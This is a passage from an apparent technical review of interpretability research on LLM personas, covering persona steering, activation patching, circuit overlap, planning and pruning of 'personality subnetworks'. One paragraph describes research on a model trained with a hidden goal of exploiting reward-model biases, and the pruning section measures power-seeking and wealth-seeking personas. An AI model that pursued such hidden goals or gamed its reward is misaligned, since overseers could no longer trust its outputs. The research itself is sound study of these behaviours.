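A head scores high if it contributes strongly in the same direction as the whole block. Three heads in layer 20 of Qwen and three in layer 14 of Llama scored high across the personas. The main exception was again hallucination in Qwen, for which the researchers used three heads in layer 19. Steering any of the main heads on its own raised the trait scores. In two larger models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-30B, such heads appeared in several layers.

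Removing attention heads gives better evidence than steering them, because it doesn't force an unusual vector into the residual stream. The researchers instructed Qwen to show a trait and set the outputs of the high-scoring heads to zero, one layer after another. Trait scores fell sharply, which didn't happen when they removed random heads. Coherence and MMLU scores stayed stable, and Qwen could still follow instructions without the high-scoring heads in layers 20 and 15. Results for Llama were similar.

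The model can thus recall facts without the heads that carry a persona's manner. This agrees with Danilov and colleagues, who found that most tone features in Gemma also worked when another character was speaking. The results give no evidence that an evil persona has its own store of facts, and a duplicate store would take a lot of resources to learn. But they don't rule one out, because removing the heads could switch the model back to an equally good store belonging to the Assistant.

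Steering through the three heads also reduced coherence less than steering the whole stream. The researchers calculated the average trait score they could reach while coherence stayed at 80 or above. For humour in Qwen, starting from a neutral prompt, that score was 60.7 through the heads and 17.8 through the stream after the feed-forward block, so making the model funny did not require most of the incoherence. Steering through the heads did best in 20 of 24 comparisons across the two models.

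However, manner and skill aren't fully separate. Steering towards harmful traits through the attention heads sometimes lowered MMLU and IFEval scores more than steering the residual stream did. The researchers conclude that harmful responses involve circuits that partly overlap with those used for factual reasoning and instruction following.

### Reasoning under ten personalities

In *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) report much larger effects. They steered models towards ten personalities, a high and a low version of each of the Big Five, a standard set of human personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). For each trait, they looked for feed-forward neurons that were active more often in high-trait text than in low-trait text, or the reverse. They then raised the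 activations of neurons associated with the desired personality and suppressed those associated with its opposite.

The researchers tested four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on six benchmarks. On BBH, a collection of tasks that require several steps of reasoning, every personality lowered every model's score. Low extraversion lowered it the most, by an average of 39.5%. If this means percentage points, as the paper's definition implies, the average fell from about 62% to 22%, which is below the 36% scored by an unsteered Qwen model with only 1.5 billion parameters. But on IFEval, every personality raised the average score, by 10.9% to 15.1%.

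Raising and lowering extraversion both reduced BBH scores, as did raising and lowering each of the other four traits. If extraversion controlled access to reasoning, we would expect raising and lowering it to have different effects, perhaps even opposite ones. The results suggest that changing the neurons harmed reasoning whatever personality the change was meant to produce.

The size of the effect depended on the personality. Across models and benchmarks, models steered toward high openness scored about 11 points higher than those steered toward low openness, and the gap for extraversion was about 10 points in the same direction. The differences matched findings about human personality in 14 of 19 comparisons. If each comparison were an independent coin toss, at least 14 would match about 3% of the time, but the comparisons reuse the same models and traits, so this is weaker evidence than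 it looks. The low versions may also have scored worse simply because steering toward them disturbed the network more.

Researchers could estimate general damage by changing the same number of random neurons by the same amount and measuring the resulting loss. Chen, Wang and colleagues report no such control. Each model answered identical questions with no randomness in how it chose tokens, so the intervention caused the changes. But without the control, the experiment can't separate the effect of a personality from that of disturbing many neurons.

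Damage to the model doesn't explain the gains on IFEval, and personality doesn't explain them well either, because they occurred with both versions of all five traits. Steering may have made the replies plainer or shorter, which could help them pass a strict check of their form.

In the Qwen2.5 family, the effects on BBH and GSM8K were largest at 7 billion parameters and close to noise at 14 billion, while the effect on IFEval remained. Perhaps the larger model has more spare components, so the same steering disrupts it less, or perhaps its reasoning depends less on personality. Either way, these results give little reason to think that a large model loses its ability to reason when it takes on an introverted persona.

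Chen, Wang and colleagues also propose choosing a personality to suit each question. Their method finds the most similar earlier question, tries every personality that solved it, and counts a success if any of them solves the new one. It scored 52% on GPQA, a difficult science test, compared with 42% for the best single setting. This improvement is almost no evidence about whether different personalities own different knowledge, because the method allows several attempts at each question and the single setting only one. GPQA questions have four options, so three independent guesses would include the right answer 58% of the time. The unsteered models were also close to guessing on this test, and the Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters did better than the one with 7 billion.

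### Why the results differ

Both studies tested Qwen2.5-7B, so the choice of model can't be the whole explanation. The kind of task probably matters more. A model can answer an MMLU question by retrieving one fact and choosing a letter, but a multi-step problem gives steering many chances to cause an error. If a steered model gets each step right 97% of the time, it completes a 20-step task only 54% of the time. The same small disturbance could therefore barely lower scores in one study and lower them sharply in the other.

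The interventions also target different parts of the model. Izawa and colleagues found that steering the output of a single feed-forward block had little effect on any trait, so producing a personality through feed-forward neurons may require changing many of them or changing them a lot. Because of superposition, a neuron that is active in extraverted text may also help with arithmetic, and raising its activation could disturb both. The three attention heads seem more specialised, at least for manner.

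Answer format could exaggerate the losses. A steered model may reason correctly but give its answer in a form that the grading program can't read. For this reason, Chen, Wang and colleagues used lenient rules to extract answers on GSM8K, but they used standard scoring scripts elsewhere. The problem is less likely on MMLU, where the model only has to choose among a few letters.

On IFEval, the only benchmark both studies used, scores fell modestly when Izawa and colleagues steered the residual stream but rose when Chen, Wang and colleagues changed neurons. We would learn more from running BBH on Qwen2.5-7B while steering only the three attention heads than from either result. If reasoning held up while the trait changed just as much, the losses in the neuron study would look like damage from changing the neurons.

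### Steering roles within a chain of reasoning

*Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) steers the model along directions that relate more closely to problem solving itself. The researchers computed directions for eight roles, including an interpreter who restates the question, an explorer who tries out ideas, a verifier who checks results and an arbiter who commits to an answer. These roles are closer to stages of one character's thinking than to separate characters. The "polylogue" is a record of how strongly the model's activations align with each role as it writes, and the researchers stress that it doesn't imply several voices or agents.

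They first looked for patterns in this record that predicted correct answers. In one model, responses that aligned more closely with the monitor, a role that tracks progress and detects confusion, in their late paragraphs were more likely to be wrong. For each model, they then picked the five most predictive combinations of role and paragraph, and steered towards or away from the role when the model reached that paragraph. The table shows the percentage of 504 MMLU-Pro questions that each model answered correctly.

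| Model | Layer | Strength | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0 | 2.0 | 63.3 | 64.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 23 | 2.0 | 62.3 | 64.5 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 9 | 2.5 | 53.0 | 38.5 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | 31 | 0.5 | 44.4 | 48.8 |

The gain for the first Qwen model is four questions. Herrmann and colleagues do not estimate statistical significance and advise caution about the smaller gains. The loss for Phi-4 is about 73 questions, far too many to dismiss as noise.

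It is also unclear how much the roles matter. Eight random directions predicted correct answers about as well as the eight role directions did. The researchers compared steered models only with unsteered ones, not with models steered in random directions. The role directions also overlapped heavily, so they behaved more like two to four independent directions than eight.

Phi-4's loss could have several causes. Herrmann and colleagues suggest reading the steered answers to see whether the text became less fluent or the steering brought in a role at the wrong time. They also suggest choosing the layer and strength again, because they had tuned these on a different set of personas. Steering might also have made Phi-4 reason for longer and reach their limit of 3,072 tokens per sequence before giving an answer.

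Steering can change a score without damaging a circuit or closing a gate inside it. In one example from the study, the researchers steered the DeepSeek model towards the arbiter in its fourth paragraph, and it committed to an answer and stopped reasoning. Impatience could lower a character's exam results in the same way. The algebra circuit might still work well, but the character would write too few steps to use it.

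### Telling damage from gating

If researchers steer a model from the physicist persona towards the ten-year-old persona and the share of equations it solves falls from 90% to 40%, either kind of gating could explain the drop. But the steering may also have disrupted the algebra circuit, in which case the score is weak evidence of how the model normally plays a child.

Steering just as hard in random directions and in the opposite direction is a better check than checking only whether the text still makes sense. If steering toward "older" and steering toward "younger" both lower the score to 40%, the drop has little to do with age. Coherence is not enough because a model can lose fluency and keep its knowledge, as Qwen did when its MMLU scores held after its prose had collapsed. Fluent prose could also hide a small error in every calculation. Combined steering needs its own controls, because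 Zeng and colleagues found that adding two trait directions at full strength sometimes weakened both traits.

Researchers can also check which skills fail and how. A ten-year-old persona should struggle with 4x − 7 = 2x + 9 but still be able to count to twenty or repeat a sentence. If it loses those abilities too, steering has probably damaged the network. A child might wrongly answer 4 but would not write a string of unrelated symbols.

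Researchers can also produce the same character by another method. If steering three attention heads makes the model equally childlike but leaves its algebra intact, the childlike persona didn't cause the earlier loss. A system prompt disturbs the model even less because the network produces its own activations, so tests of prompted characters avoid this kind of damage. If the loss appears with every method, the persona is more likely to be gating the skill, and researchers can use a probe to look for the missing 8 in the activations.

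Preserved skill is easier to interpret, provided the trait has clearly changed, the text is still coherent and the test requires real work from the steered network. It then supports the view that personas share machinery, because separate components would have to perform equally well by coincidence. The experiment in which Izawa and colleagues removed heads comes closest to meeting these conditions, but mainly for recalling facts. None of these experiments shows a model solving long problems equally well in two clearly different personas. Even if one did, researchers would still need to remove components to rule out two equally good circuits.

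## Circuit tracing of reasoning and planning across characters

To rule out the possibility that personas use separate but equally good circuits, researchers have to find the heads and layers that produce each persona's answer and check whether they are the same. Few studies do this. One, from 2025, copies activations between personas that answer the same questions. Nearly all other circuit studies compare tasks, languages or models without varying the persona, so applying their results to personas is extrapolation.

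### Changing one word of the system prompt

Poonia and Jain (2025), in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, gave about 14,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU to Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a small chat model with 16 layers. The system prompt told the model it was a helpful assistant or one of 16 kinds of student. Four kinds were racial or national (such as Asian or British), four were colours, four were flattering (such as good or sharp) and four were unflattering (such as bad or dumb). Every prompt ended with "The best answer is", so the model had to give a letter without first writing out any reasoning.

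The persona hardly affected the scores. The table shows how many questions one or both personas answered correctly, for five of the study's ten pairs.

| First persona | Second persona | Both right | Only the first right | Only the second right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good student | Bad student | 6,834 | 272 | 245 |
| Good student | Sharp student | 7,035 | 71 | 72 |
| Dumb student | Bad student | 6,824 | 237 | 255 |
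| Helpful assistant | Asian student | 6,846 | 262 | 227 |
| Helpful assistant | White student | 6,808 | 300 | 246 |

The good student answered 27 more questions correctly than the bad one, or 0.2% of the total. If each of the 517 questions that only one of them got right were a coin toss, a gap at least that large would come up about a quarter of the time. The probability the model gave to the correct letter, a finer measure, averaged 0.27 percentage points lower for the unflattering personas than for the flattering ones, a tiny difference but too consistent to be chance.

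For the patching experiment, Poonia and Jain took the questions that the first persona in a pair got right and the second got wrong. They ran the model as the second persona, copied in the output of one block from the first persona's run, and measured how far the correct letter gained on the others:

$$\Delta_r = (z'_c - z_c) - (\bar{z}' - \bar{z}).$$

Here $z_c$ is the score of the correct letter, $\bar{z}$ is the average score of all four letters, and the primes mark the scores after patching. If patching raises the correct letter's score by 0.5 and the average by 0.1, $\Delta_r$ is 0.4.

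Feed-forward layers 1 to 3 and attention layers 9 to 11 had larger effects in all ten pairs. In the first feed-forward layer, patching only the position of the persona word (such as "bad") worked almost as well as patching every position. In later layers, patching that position soon had little effect. The researchers also swapped each feed-forward layer's contribution only at the end of the network, where no other layer could process it. Only the last few layers then had any effect, so the early ones must influence the answer through later layers.

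Of 512 attention heads patched one at a time, eight strongly favoured the correct answer and four strongly opposed it. The eight are in layers 9 to 15, with three in layer 11. Five of the twelve consistently gave extra attention to words for race. Replacing early feed-forward activations from a racial persona's run with those from a flattering or unflattering persona's run made these five heads attend much less to the persona word.

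This fits a fairly simple route in which the first layers turn the word "bad" into a richer description of the speaker, and heads in the middle layers pass that description to the position where the model is about to answer. Later layers then combine it with what the network has worked out about the question. The persona would be an input to shared machinery, much as Carla's name was in the stories about drinks. Results for a larger Llama model, with 3 billion parameters, were mostly similar, but Qwen 2.5 1.5B also showed large effects in its first attention layer and its eighteenth feed-forward layer. The researchers patched individual heads only in the smallest Llama.

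### Other explanations for the pattern

The experiment's design partly forces this route. The two prompts differ by one word, or by two when one persona is the helpful assistant, so any difference in the answer has to start there and reach the last position through attention. A change from "a student" to "a pupil" would have to take the same route. The word's meaning does seem to matter, since patching between the good and the sharp student had noticeably smaller effects than patching between other pairs. But the study had no control in which the changed word was irrelevant to who was speaking.

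Patching between personas also reveals only components whose activations differ. If a head retrieves the same fact in the same way for the good and the bad student, copying its output from one run to the other changes nothing. The study therefore shows where information about the persona takes effect, but not which components retrieved the answer. The middle heads could be passing a description of the speaker to layers that the personas share, or activating different components for each persona.

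Another problem is that the model was probably close to undecided on the selected questions, since for every pair, fewer than 4% of questions were ones that one persona got right and the other got wrong. A slight preference for the letter B could decide such a question without any change in what the model can recall. Shuffling the options would help to show whether the persona affects the model's recall of facts or its preference for certain letters.

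Patching from the helpful assistant's run into the Asian student's had a large effect, which Poonia and Jain interpret as removing a bias that hampers reasoning. But they chose only questions that the assistant got right and the student got wrong, so patching could hardly have made the answers worse. The student was right and the assistant wrong on another 227 questions.

### Measuring how much two circuits overlap

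A better test would find the circuit that each persona uses for a task and compare the two. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union, the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in at least one:

$$\text{IoU}(C_1, C_2) = \frac{|C_1 \cap C_2|}{|C_1 \cup C_2|}.$$

Suppose a model has 1,024 attention heads, and the Assistant and the physicist each rely on 40 of them to solve equations. If they share 34 heads, the two circuits contain 40 + 40 − 34 = 46 distinct heads in total, and the overlap is 34/46, or 74%. Two random sets of 40 would share about 40 × 40/1,024 ≈ 1.6 heads, for an overlap of 2%.

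Two circuits can easily overlap more than chance predicts, because some heads help with almost any task that involves reading numbers. Finding the Assistant's circuit twice, using different equations each time, would give a more informative baseline. If the two versions had 36 heads in common, the overlap would be 36/44, or 82%, and 74% between personas would be close to the most one could expect. Larger circuits also overlap more by chance. If researchers kept the top 512 heads for each persona, random choice alone would give an overlap of 33%. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which compares circuits for different judging tasks, therefore reports overlap at a range of sizes.

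In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) found that the circuits for two tasks in GPT2-Medium share 25 of their 32 attention heads, or 78%. In one task, the text says that Matthew and Robert had fun at school and that Robert gave a ring to someone, and the model should continue with "Matthew". In the other, the model is given a list of coloured objects and must name the colour of one of them. Both circuits begin with heads that detect a repeated word and end with heads that copy a word from earlier in the text. The names circuit has four further heads, three of which direct the copying heads away from the wrong words, while the colours circuit has three that direct them towards the right one.

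Despite this overlap, the model got only 49.6% of the colours right, although it always preferred the right name in the names task. The three heads that should have ruled out wrong options were active in the colours task, but they spread their signal over all the colours. When Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads to work as they do in the names task, accuracy rose to 93.7%. The study didn't involve personas, but it shows how a shared component can fail in one context because it receives the wrong input. A child persona's bad algebra could have a similar cause, and a similar repair might work.

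### Testing whether one persona's circuit is enough for another

At the example's 74% overlap, each circuit has six heads that the other lacks. If the physicist needs one of its own six to divide 16 by 2, the Assistant's circuit won't solve the physicist's equation. Researchers can test this by running the model as the physicist with only the Assistant's circuit intact.

Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, describe the procedure for tasks, and it carries over easily to personas. The model first solves 4x − 7 = 2x + 9 as the physicist. It then solves a corrupted version, say 4x − 7 = 2x + 5, whose answer is 6, again as the physicist. Finally, it gets the original equation once more, but every component outside the Assistant's circuit takes its activation from the corrupted run. If $m$ is the score for "8" minus the score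 for "6", the faithfulness of the Assistant's circuit is

$$F = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

If $m$ is 3 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and 2.1 in the patched run, $F$ is 5.1/6, or 0.85. The Assistant's circuit would then perform most of the computation behind the physicist's answer. The physicist is the speaker in all three runs, so the information about the persona doesn't change, and only the information about the equation has to pass through the Assistant's circuit.

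The overlap between two circuits poorly predicts transfer, meaning how well one circuit performs the other's task. In *Circuit Compositions* (2024), most pairs of circuits for editing strings overlapped by 20% to 30%. The circuits for reversing, swapping and shifting overlapped by 36% to 42%, yet they did worse on one another's tasks than other circuits did. Kisako and colleagues, by contrast, found circuits with little overlap that could partly perform each other's tasks, perhaps because a few common connections mattered far more than the rest. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) measured overlap and transfer separately, and found almost no transfer between most pairs of tasks.

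A high $F$ doesn't prove that the physicist normally uses the Assistant's circuit. The network might have two circuits, either of which would be enough. Removing the Assistant's circuit while the physicist solves equations would help settle this, provided no spare components take over. Measuring $F$ also requires a persona that answers correctly. If the child writes 4 for both equations, the clean and corrupted runs may score almost the same, and dividing by that small difference gives a meaningless number. Transplanting activations between personas suits the child better. Even for correct answers, faithfulness can change a lot with small details of how researchers replace the other activations, as *Judge Circuits* warns. None of these studies measured faithfulness between personas.

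### Reuse across wording and languages

Kisako and colleagues found that the circuit a model uses depends more on the skill a prompt requires than on the prompt's wording. They studied ten tasks in five models with up to 8 billion parameters. Calculating "2 * 1 + 3" and calculating "two times one plus three" used similar circuits, but spelling out "2 * 1 + 3" in words used a noticeably different circuit from calculating it. The arithmetic circuits also overlapped little with those for grammar and word meaning, and neither group performed well on the other's tasks.

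Physicist and lawyer characters need the same skill to solve the same equation, so by this reasoning they should use much the same circuit. The separation from grammar would also help explain how a model can change its style without losing its ability to do arithmetic. The prediction is less clear for a child character, because an instruction to write as a ten-year-old may turn "solve this" into "predict a plausible mistake", which is a different task and could use a different circuit.

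Changing the language is a closer analogy to changing the persona than changing the task is, because the question and the right answer stay the same. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Anthropic's small model Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They replaced the model's feed-forward layers with a close imitation built from 30 million interpretable features, then traced which features influenced one another and the answer. They checked the result by changing those features in the original model.

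Of 27 features the researchers classed as multilingual, 20 were active for all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to stay in the simplified circuit for all three. When the researchers replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in each language. They could also replace "small" with "hot", or change the language of the answer without disrupting the rest of the calculation. The model thus handles the operation, the word and the language fairly separately. A persona might be another such part, though unlike a change of language, playing a child who misunderstands something changes which answer the model should give.

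The same model also reuses components for addition. A feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 was active for 36 + 59. It was also active in a table of astronomical measurements and in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where it helped the model predict the year 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with a feature for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. Astronomers and engineers write such texts, so this is some evidence that a model uses the same arithmetic components to imitate different authors. But the researchers varied the document, not the character, and they tested only a few cases.

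This method would be difficult to apply to personas. Lindsey and colleagues report that it gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. It also takes the attention patterns as given and doesn't explain what caused them, so it could miss the step at which an instruction about the persona changes the result.

### Two-step recall and planning

Lindsey and colleagues also studied reasoning that the model doesn't write down. To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku activates features for Texas and then features for Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". A more direct connection from Dallas to Austin is also active at the same time. If a persona blocked the two-step route, this shortcut could still produce the right answer, so a correct answer wouldn't show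 that the persona's reasoning was intact.

When the model plans, a word it hasn't written yet affects the words before it. After "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, then wrote a line that ended in "rabbit". The researchers found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In 25 other poems, they added features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the new line ended with the chosen word 70% of the time.

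Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, count a model as planning when its representation of a future word causes it to write both that word and a context that suits the word. They tested Qwen-3 models on prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to choose "an" because "accountant" comes next. Of the models whose circuits they traced, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, succeeded consistently. Removing the features for the planned word made "an" less likely, and strengthening them made it more likely.

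Smaller models could work out that one dog was left but still wrote "there are 1 dog". They failed to use this information in time to choose the right verb, even though no persona was suppressing it. So when a persona makes a mistake and the correct answer is present in the activations, the persona may not be suppressing it. Hanna and Ameisen found that, in longer rhymes, the Qwen models often identified a rhyme early but seldom wrote the line to lead up to it.

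The place where a plan takes effect also differs between models. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe could decode the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break. But patching those activations changed the rhyme only in Gemma-3-27B, where the new line took the patched-in rhyme up to 63% of the time. The other models kept relying on the last word of the first line. *What's the plan?* (2026) similarly finds that steering works at the last word for every model tested, but at the line break only for some, including Gemma-3-27B.

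Ma and Rui traced most of the effect in Gemma-3-27B to five attention heads that carry information about the rhyme to the line break. Patching up to three of them at once did almost nothing, but patching all five at the line break made the model produce the other rhyme 46% of the time. A search that removes one head at a time could therefore miss such a circuit, whether it handles a rhyme or a persona.

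None of these planning experiments compared personas. Researchers could have Gemma-3-27B write couplets as a pirate and as a professor and patch the same five heads in each case. If the heads mattered equally for both, the two characters would probably share the machinery for planning rhymes.

### Circuits that the Assistant switches on

A few experiments vary the speaker by comparing ordinary text with a dialogue between a user and the Assistant. One uses Michael Batkin, a name that Claude 3.5 Haiku doesn't recognise. The model completes the plain sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with an invented answer, pickleball. In the dialogue, the Assistant apologises and says that it can't find such a person.

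Lindsey and colleagues traced the apology to a group of "can't answer" features, which the dialogue format activates by default. Features for sport still push the Assistant towards naming a sport, but the "can't answer" features outweigh them. If the question is about Michael Jordan, features for familiar people and known answers suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "basketball". When the researchers activated the known-answer features for Batkin, the Assistant named a sport too. The "can't answer" features seem to act as a gate that stops a guess from reaching the output. However, the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, so the traced circuit is probably incomplete.

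The same researchers studied a model that others had trained to have a hidden goal. It was first trained on invented documents about the biases of reward models, the systems that score answers during training, and then to exploit those biases as the Assistant. A feature for the biases was active in all 100 short dialogues tested, but in only one of the same 100 messages without the dialogue format. Suppressing this feature and related ones reduced how often the model added a verse about the poem itself from about 48% to 12%. The main feature was also active while the model processed documents about the biases, so it doesn't belong only to the Assistant, although the Assistant persona appears to keep it active.

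Both comparisons change the format along with the speaker. To separate the two effects, researchers could ask the model to play a pirate within a normal dialogue. If the features stayed active, they would depend on either the dialogue format or an Assistant persona underlying the pirate. If they became inactive, the active persona would be controlling them.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a later Anthropic study, suggests where such a change could appear. It introduces a lens that estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to write, now or later, averaged over many contexts. The directions for these words form what the researchers call a workspace, which many circuits read from and write to. Suppressing the workspace leaves a model's writing fluent but impairs complex reasoning that it doesn't write down. After post-training,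 the workspace also marks replies as fictional when the model plays a character other than Claude.

A common workspace like this would make it easier for several characters to use the same reasoning circuits. The "fictional" mark shows that the network can represent an answer as part of an act, but it doesn't show that the network has also worked out the true answer. When the network plays the ten-year-old who writes 4, the lens could show whether the correct answer, 8, ever enters the workspace.

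## Pruning studies that look for parameters belonging to one character

Pruning studies start from a character, whereas circuit studies start from a task and look for the components that carry it out. Researchers delete most of a network's weights, keep those that seem to matter most for the character, and test whether the smaller network can still play it. If an introvert and an extravert can each be played with a different set of weights, each character may own part of the network.

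Ye, Wang and colleagues make the strongest published claim that characters have their own parameters in *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks*. They extract a subnetwork for each persona without further training. Their results show that deleting weights can bring out a character, but are much weaker evidence that each character has its own weights, because the subnetworks for opposite personalities are almost identical.

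### Making a mask for one persona

For each persona, the researchers ran 128 sentences of matching text through the model and recorded the average size of each activation. They then gave every weight a score:

$$S^{p}_{ij} = |w_{ij}| \cdot A_p[j].$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the weight from input $j$ to output $i$, and $A_p[j]$ is the average absolute value of input $j$ on persona $p$'s text. In each row of a weight matrix, which holds all the weights that feed one output, the researchers kept the highest-scoring share and set the rest to zero. The persona's mask records which weights stay, and the sparsity is the fraction set to zero.

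Suppose a row holds the weights 0.9, −0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the sparsity is 0.6, so two of the five stay. On introverted text, the inputs average 1, 1, 1, 2 and 1. The scores are 0.9, 0.5, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1, and the mask keeps the first two weights. If the second input averages only 0.5 on extraverted text, its score falls to 0.25, and the extravert's mask keeps the first and fourth weights. A second version of the method also accounts for how much each input varies.

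### Gains over prompting

The table shows how often Llama-2-13B gave the answer that fitted a persona. Retrieval means adding relevant examples to the prompt. The pruning rows are based on either the score above or its contrastive variant, which is designed for opposite personas.

| Method | Power-seeking (%) | Wealth-seeking (%) | Hallucination (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 41.0 | 44.0 | 58.5 |
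| Retrieval | 45.5 | 50.5 | 64.5 |
| Pruning | 51.5 | 54.5 | 89.0 |
| Contrastive pruning | 54.0 | 66.0 | 95.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 64.0 | 71.0 | 97.5 |

Pruning beat prompting on all three, but fine-tuning did better still. The comparison with prompting somewhat favors pruning, because these scores come from a base model, which hasn't been trained to follow instructions. Ye and colleagues also pruned the chat version, which reached 70.5% on wealth-seeking with contrastive pruning, but they give no score for prompting it.

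In a role-playing test based on scripts, pruning raised the same model's accuracy on *Friends* from 18% to as much as 42%. However, the prompting scores for Llama-2-13B and Llama-3-8B are identical to two decimal places on all five scripts. Two different models are very unlikely to match this closely, so at least one set of scores was probably copied by mistake.

The researchers also made masks for the 16 Myers-Briggs types, which classify people as introverted or extraverted, intuitive or sensing, feeling or thinking, and judging or perceiving. At a sparsity of 0.6, the simple score produced the intended type 7 times out of 16 (44%), and the version that uses variance did so 75% of the time. General damage from pruning couldn't produce so many different personalities on demand, so the choice of mask clearly matters. But a prompt can also bring out a persona without adding any parameters,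 so the finding that a model already contains the means to play an introvert is compatible with shared, gated or owned machinery.

### How much the masks differ

Ye and colleagues report that masks for opposite types differ by 0.75% to 1.34% on average. They don't define this ratio exactly, but the natural reading is the share of weight positions where one mask keeps a weight and the other deletes it. The figures are for a sparsity of 0.6, so each mask keeps 40% of the weights. Two masks chosen independently would differ at

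$$2 \times 0.4 \times 0.6 = 48\%$$

of positions. The last column below gives the implied intersection over union, the measure of overlap used for circuits.

| Masks compared | Positions that differ | Implied overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Introvert and extravert | 1.34% | 97% |
| Feeling and thinking | 1.08% | 97% |
| Judging and perceiving | 0.76% | 98% |
| Intuition and sensing | 0.75% | 98% |
| Two independent masks | 48% | 25% |

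If the ratio instead counts the share of one mask's weights that the other lacks, independent masks would differ by 60%. On these figures, the introvert's subnetwork is nearly the same as the extravert's under either definition.

This overlap isn't strong evidence for shared machinery either, because the scoring rule tends to produce it. The factor $|w_{ij}|$ is the same for every persona, so a large weight tends to stay in every mask. Average activations also depend heavily on what any English sentence requires, such as grammar, so a small component that only the extravert uses could easily go undetected.

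In a model with 13 billion parameters, even these differences of about 1% come to roughly 100 to 170 million weights, about as many as the earlier estimate assumed for all of algebra. Most of these weights are probably borderline, like the second and fourth weights in the example, which change places after a modest change in activation. Some of the differences may reflect only the choice of sentences, but Ye and colleagues don't report how much two masks for the same persona differ, so there is no baseline for comparison.

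Another result in the paper is hard to reconcile with these. The masks for power-seeking and wealth-seeking, two similar personas, overlap by only 40% with the simple score and 24% with the variance-based one. At a sparsity of 0.6, a 40% overlap would mean that the masks differ at 34% of positions, and a 24% overlap is about what would be expected by chance. Masks for similar personas should not differ many times more than masks for opposite ones. The researchers may have used another sparsity or compared only part of each mask, but the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

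Comparisons of activations also suggest that pruning for different personas changes the network in much the same way. At layer 25 of Llama-2-13B, activations from the networks pruned for INFJ and INFP had a cosine similarity of 0.97, where 1 means they point in the same direction. Each had a similarity of only 0.44 to those from the original network. The researchers chose this pair to illustrate a failed switch between personalities, so activations for more distinct types may be less similar.

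### Masks that the method forces apart

For opposite personas, the contrastive variant scores a weight by how differently the two texts activate its input:

$$S = |w| \cdot \phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_+ - \mu_-}{\sqrt{\sigma_+ + \sigma_-} + \varepsilon}\right).$$

Here $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the average activations for the two personas, $\sigma_+$ and $\sigma_-$ are the variances, $\varepsilon$ is a small constant, and $\phi$ is a function such as ReLU. The method assigns each weight to the persona with the higher score. For example, it excludes the weights it picked for a persona that seeks wealth from the mask for the persona that rejects wealth.

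This rule forces the masks to be separate, so their separation is not evidence about the network. The same procedure would produce separate masks from two halves of one introvert's diary. It would be more interesting if both masks kept the model's full range of skills, because the network would then have two working sets of weights for each skill. But Ye and colleagues report general benchmark scores only for the ordinary Myers-Briggs masks.

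### Restoring one layer at a time

The paper's best causal evidence comes from restoring the deleted weights in one matrix at a time while leaving the rest of the mask in place. Before pruning, Llama-3-8B answered a personality questionnaire like an ENFJ. With the full INFP mask, it gave 12 introverted answers and 2 extraverted ones, and 15 perceiving answers and 4 judging ones.

Restoring an attention matrix in the first layer changed little, but restoring a feed-forward matrix in layer 3 moved the model back towards its original type. Its perceiving answers fell from 15 to 6, and its judging answers rose from 4 to 13. Pruning that matrix was therefore part of why the model answered like an INFP.

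However, the same step reduced the feeling answers from 17 to 11. ENFJ and INFP are both feeling types, so a simple return to the original letters doesn't explain that drop. Restoring the matrix also brings back every weight that the INFP mask removed from it. If masks for other types are as similar in this model as in Llama-2-13B, they delete nearly all of those weights too. A more precise test would restore only the weights that the ENFJ mask keeps and the INFP mask deletes, and compare the result with restoring the same number of other weights.

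### What general benchmarks can detect

Pruning seemed to do little harm to general skills. The table gives Llama-3-8B's scores on MMLU and on HellaSwag, in which a model chooses the most plausible continuation of a passage.

| Network | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.378 | 0.675 |
| Pruned, simple score | 0.369 | 0.668 |
| Pruned, score with variance | 0.362 | 0.653 |

The largest loss is 2.2 percentage points, slightly more than the paper's stated maximum of 1.6%. But the original network's MMLU score is very low for this model. Guessing would score 0.25, and the 1-billion-parameter Llama that Poonia and Jain tested scored about 0.5. The test may have used a prompt that the base model handled badly. If so, the test didn't measure much of the model's knowledge, and pruning could have destroyed some of it without lowering the score. The drop of 1.6 points is also an eighth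 of the original network's margin over guessing.

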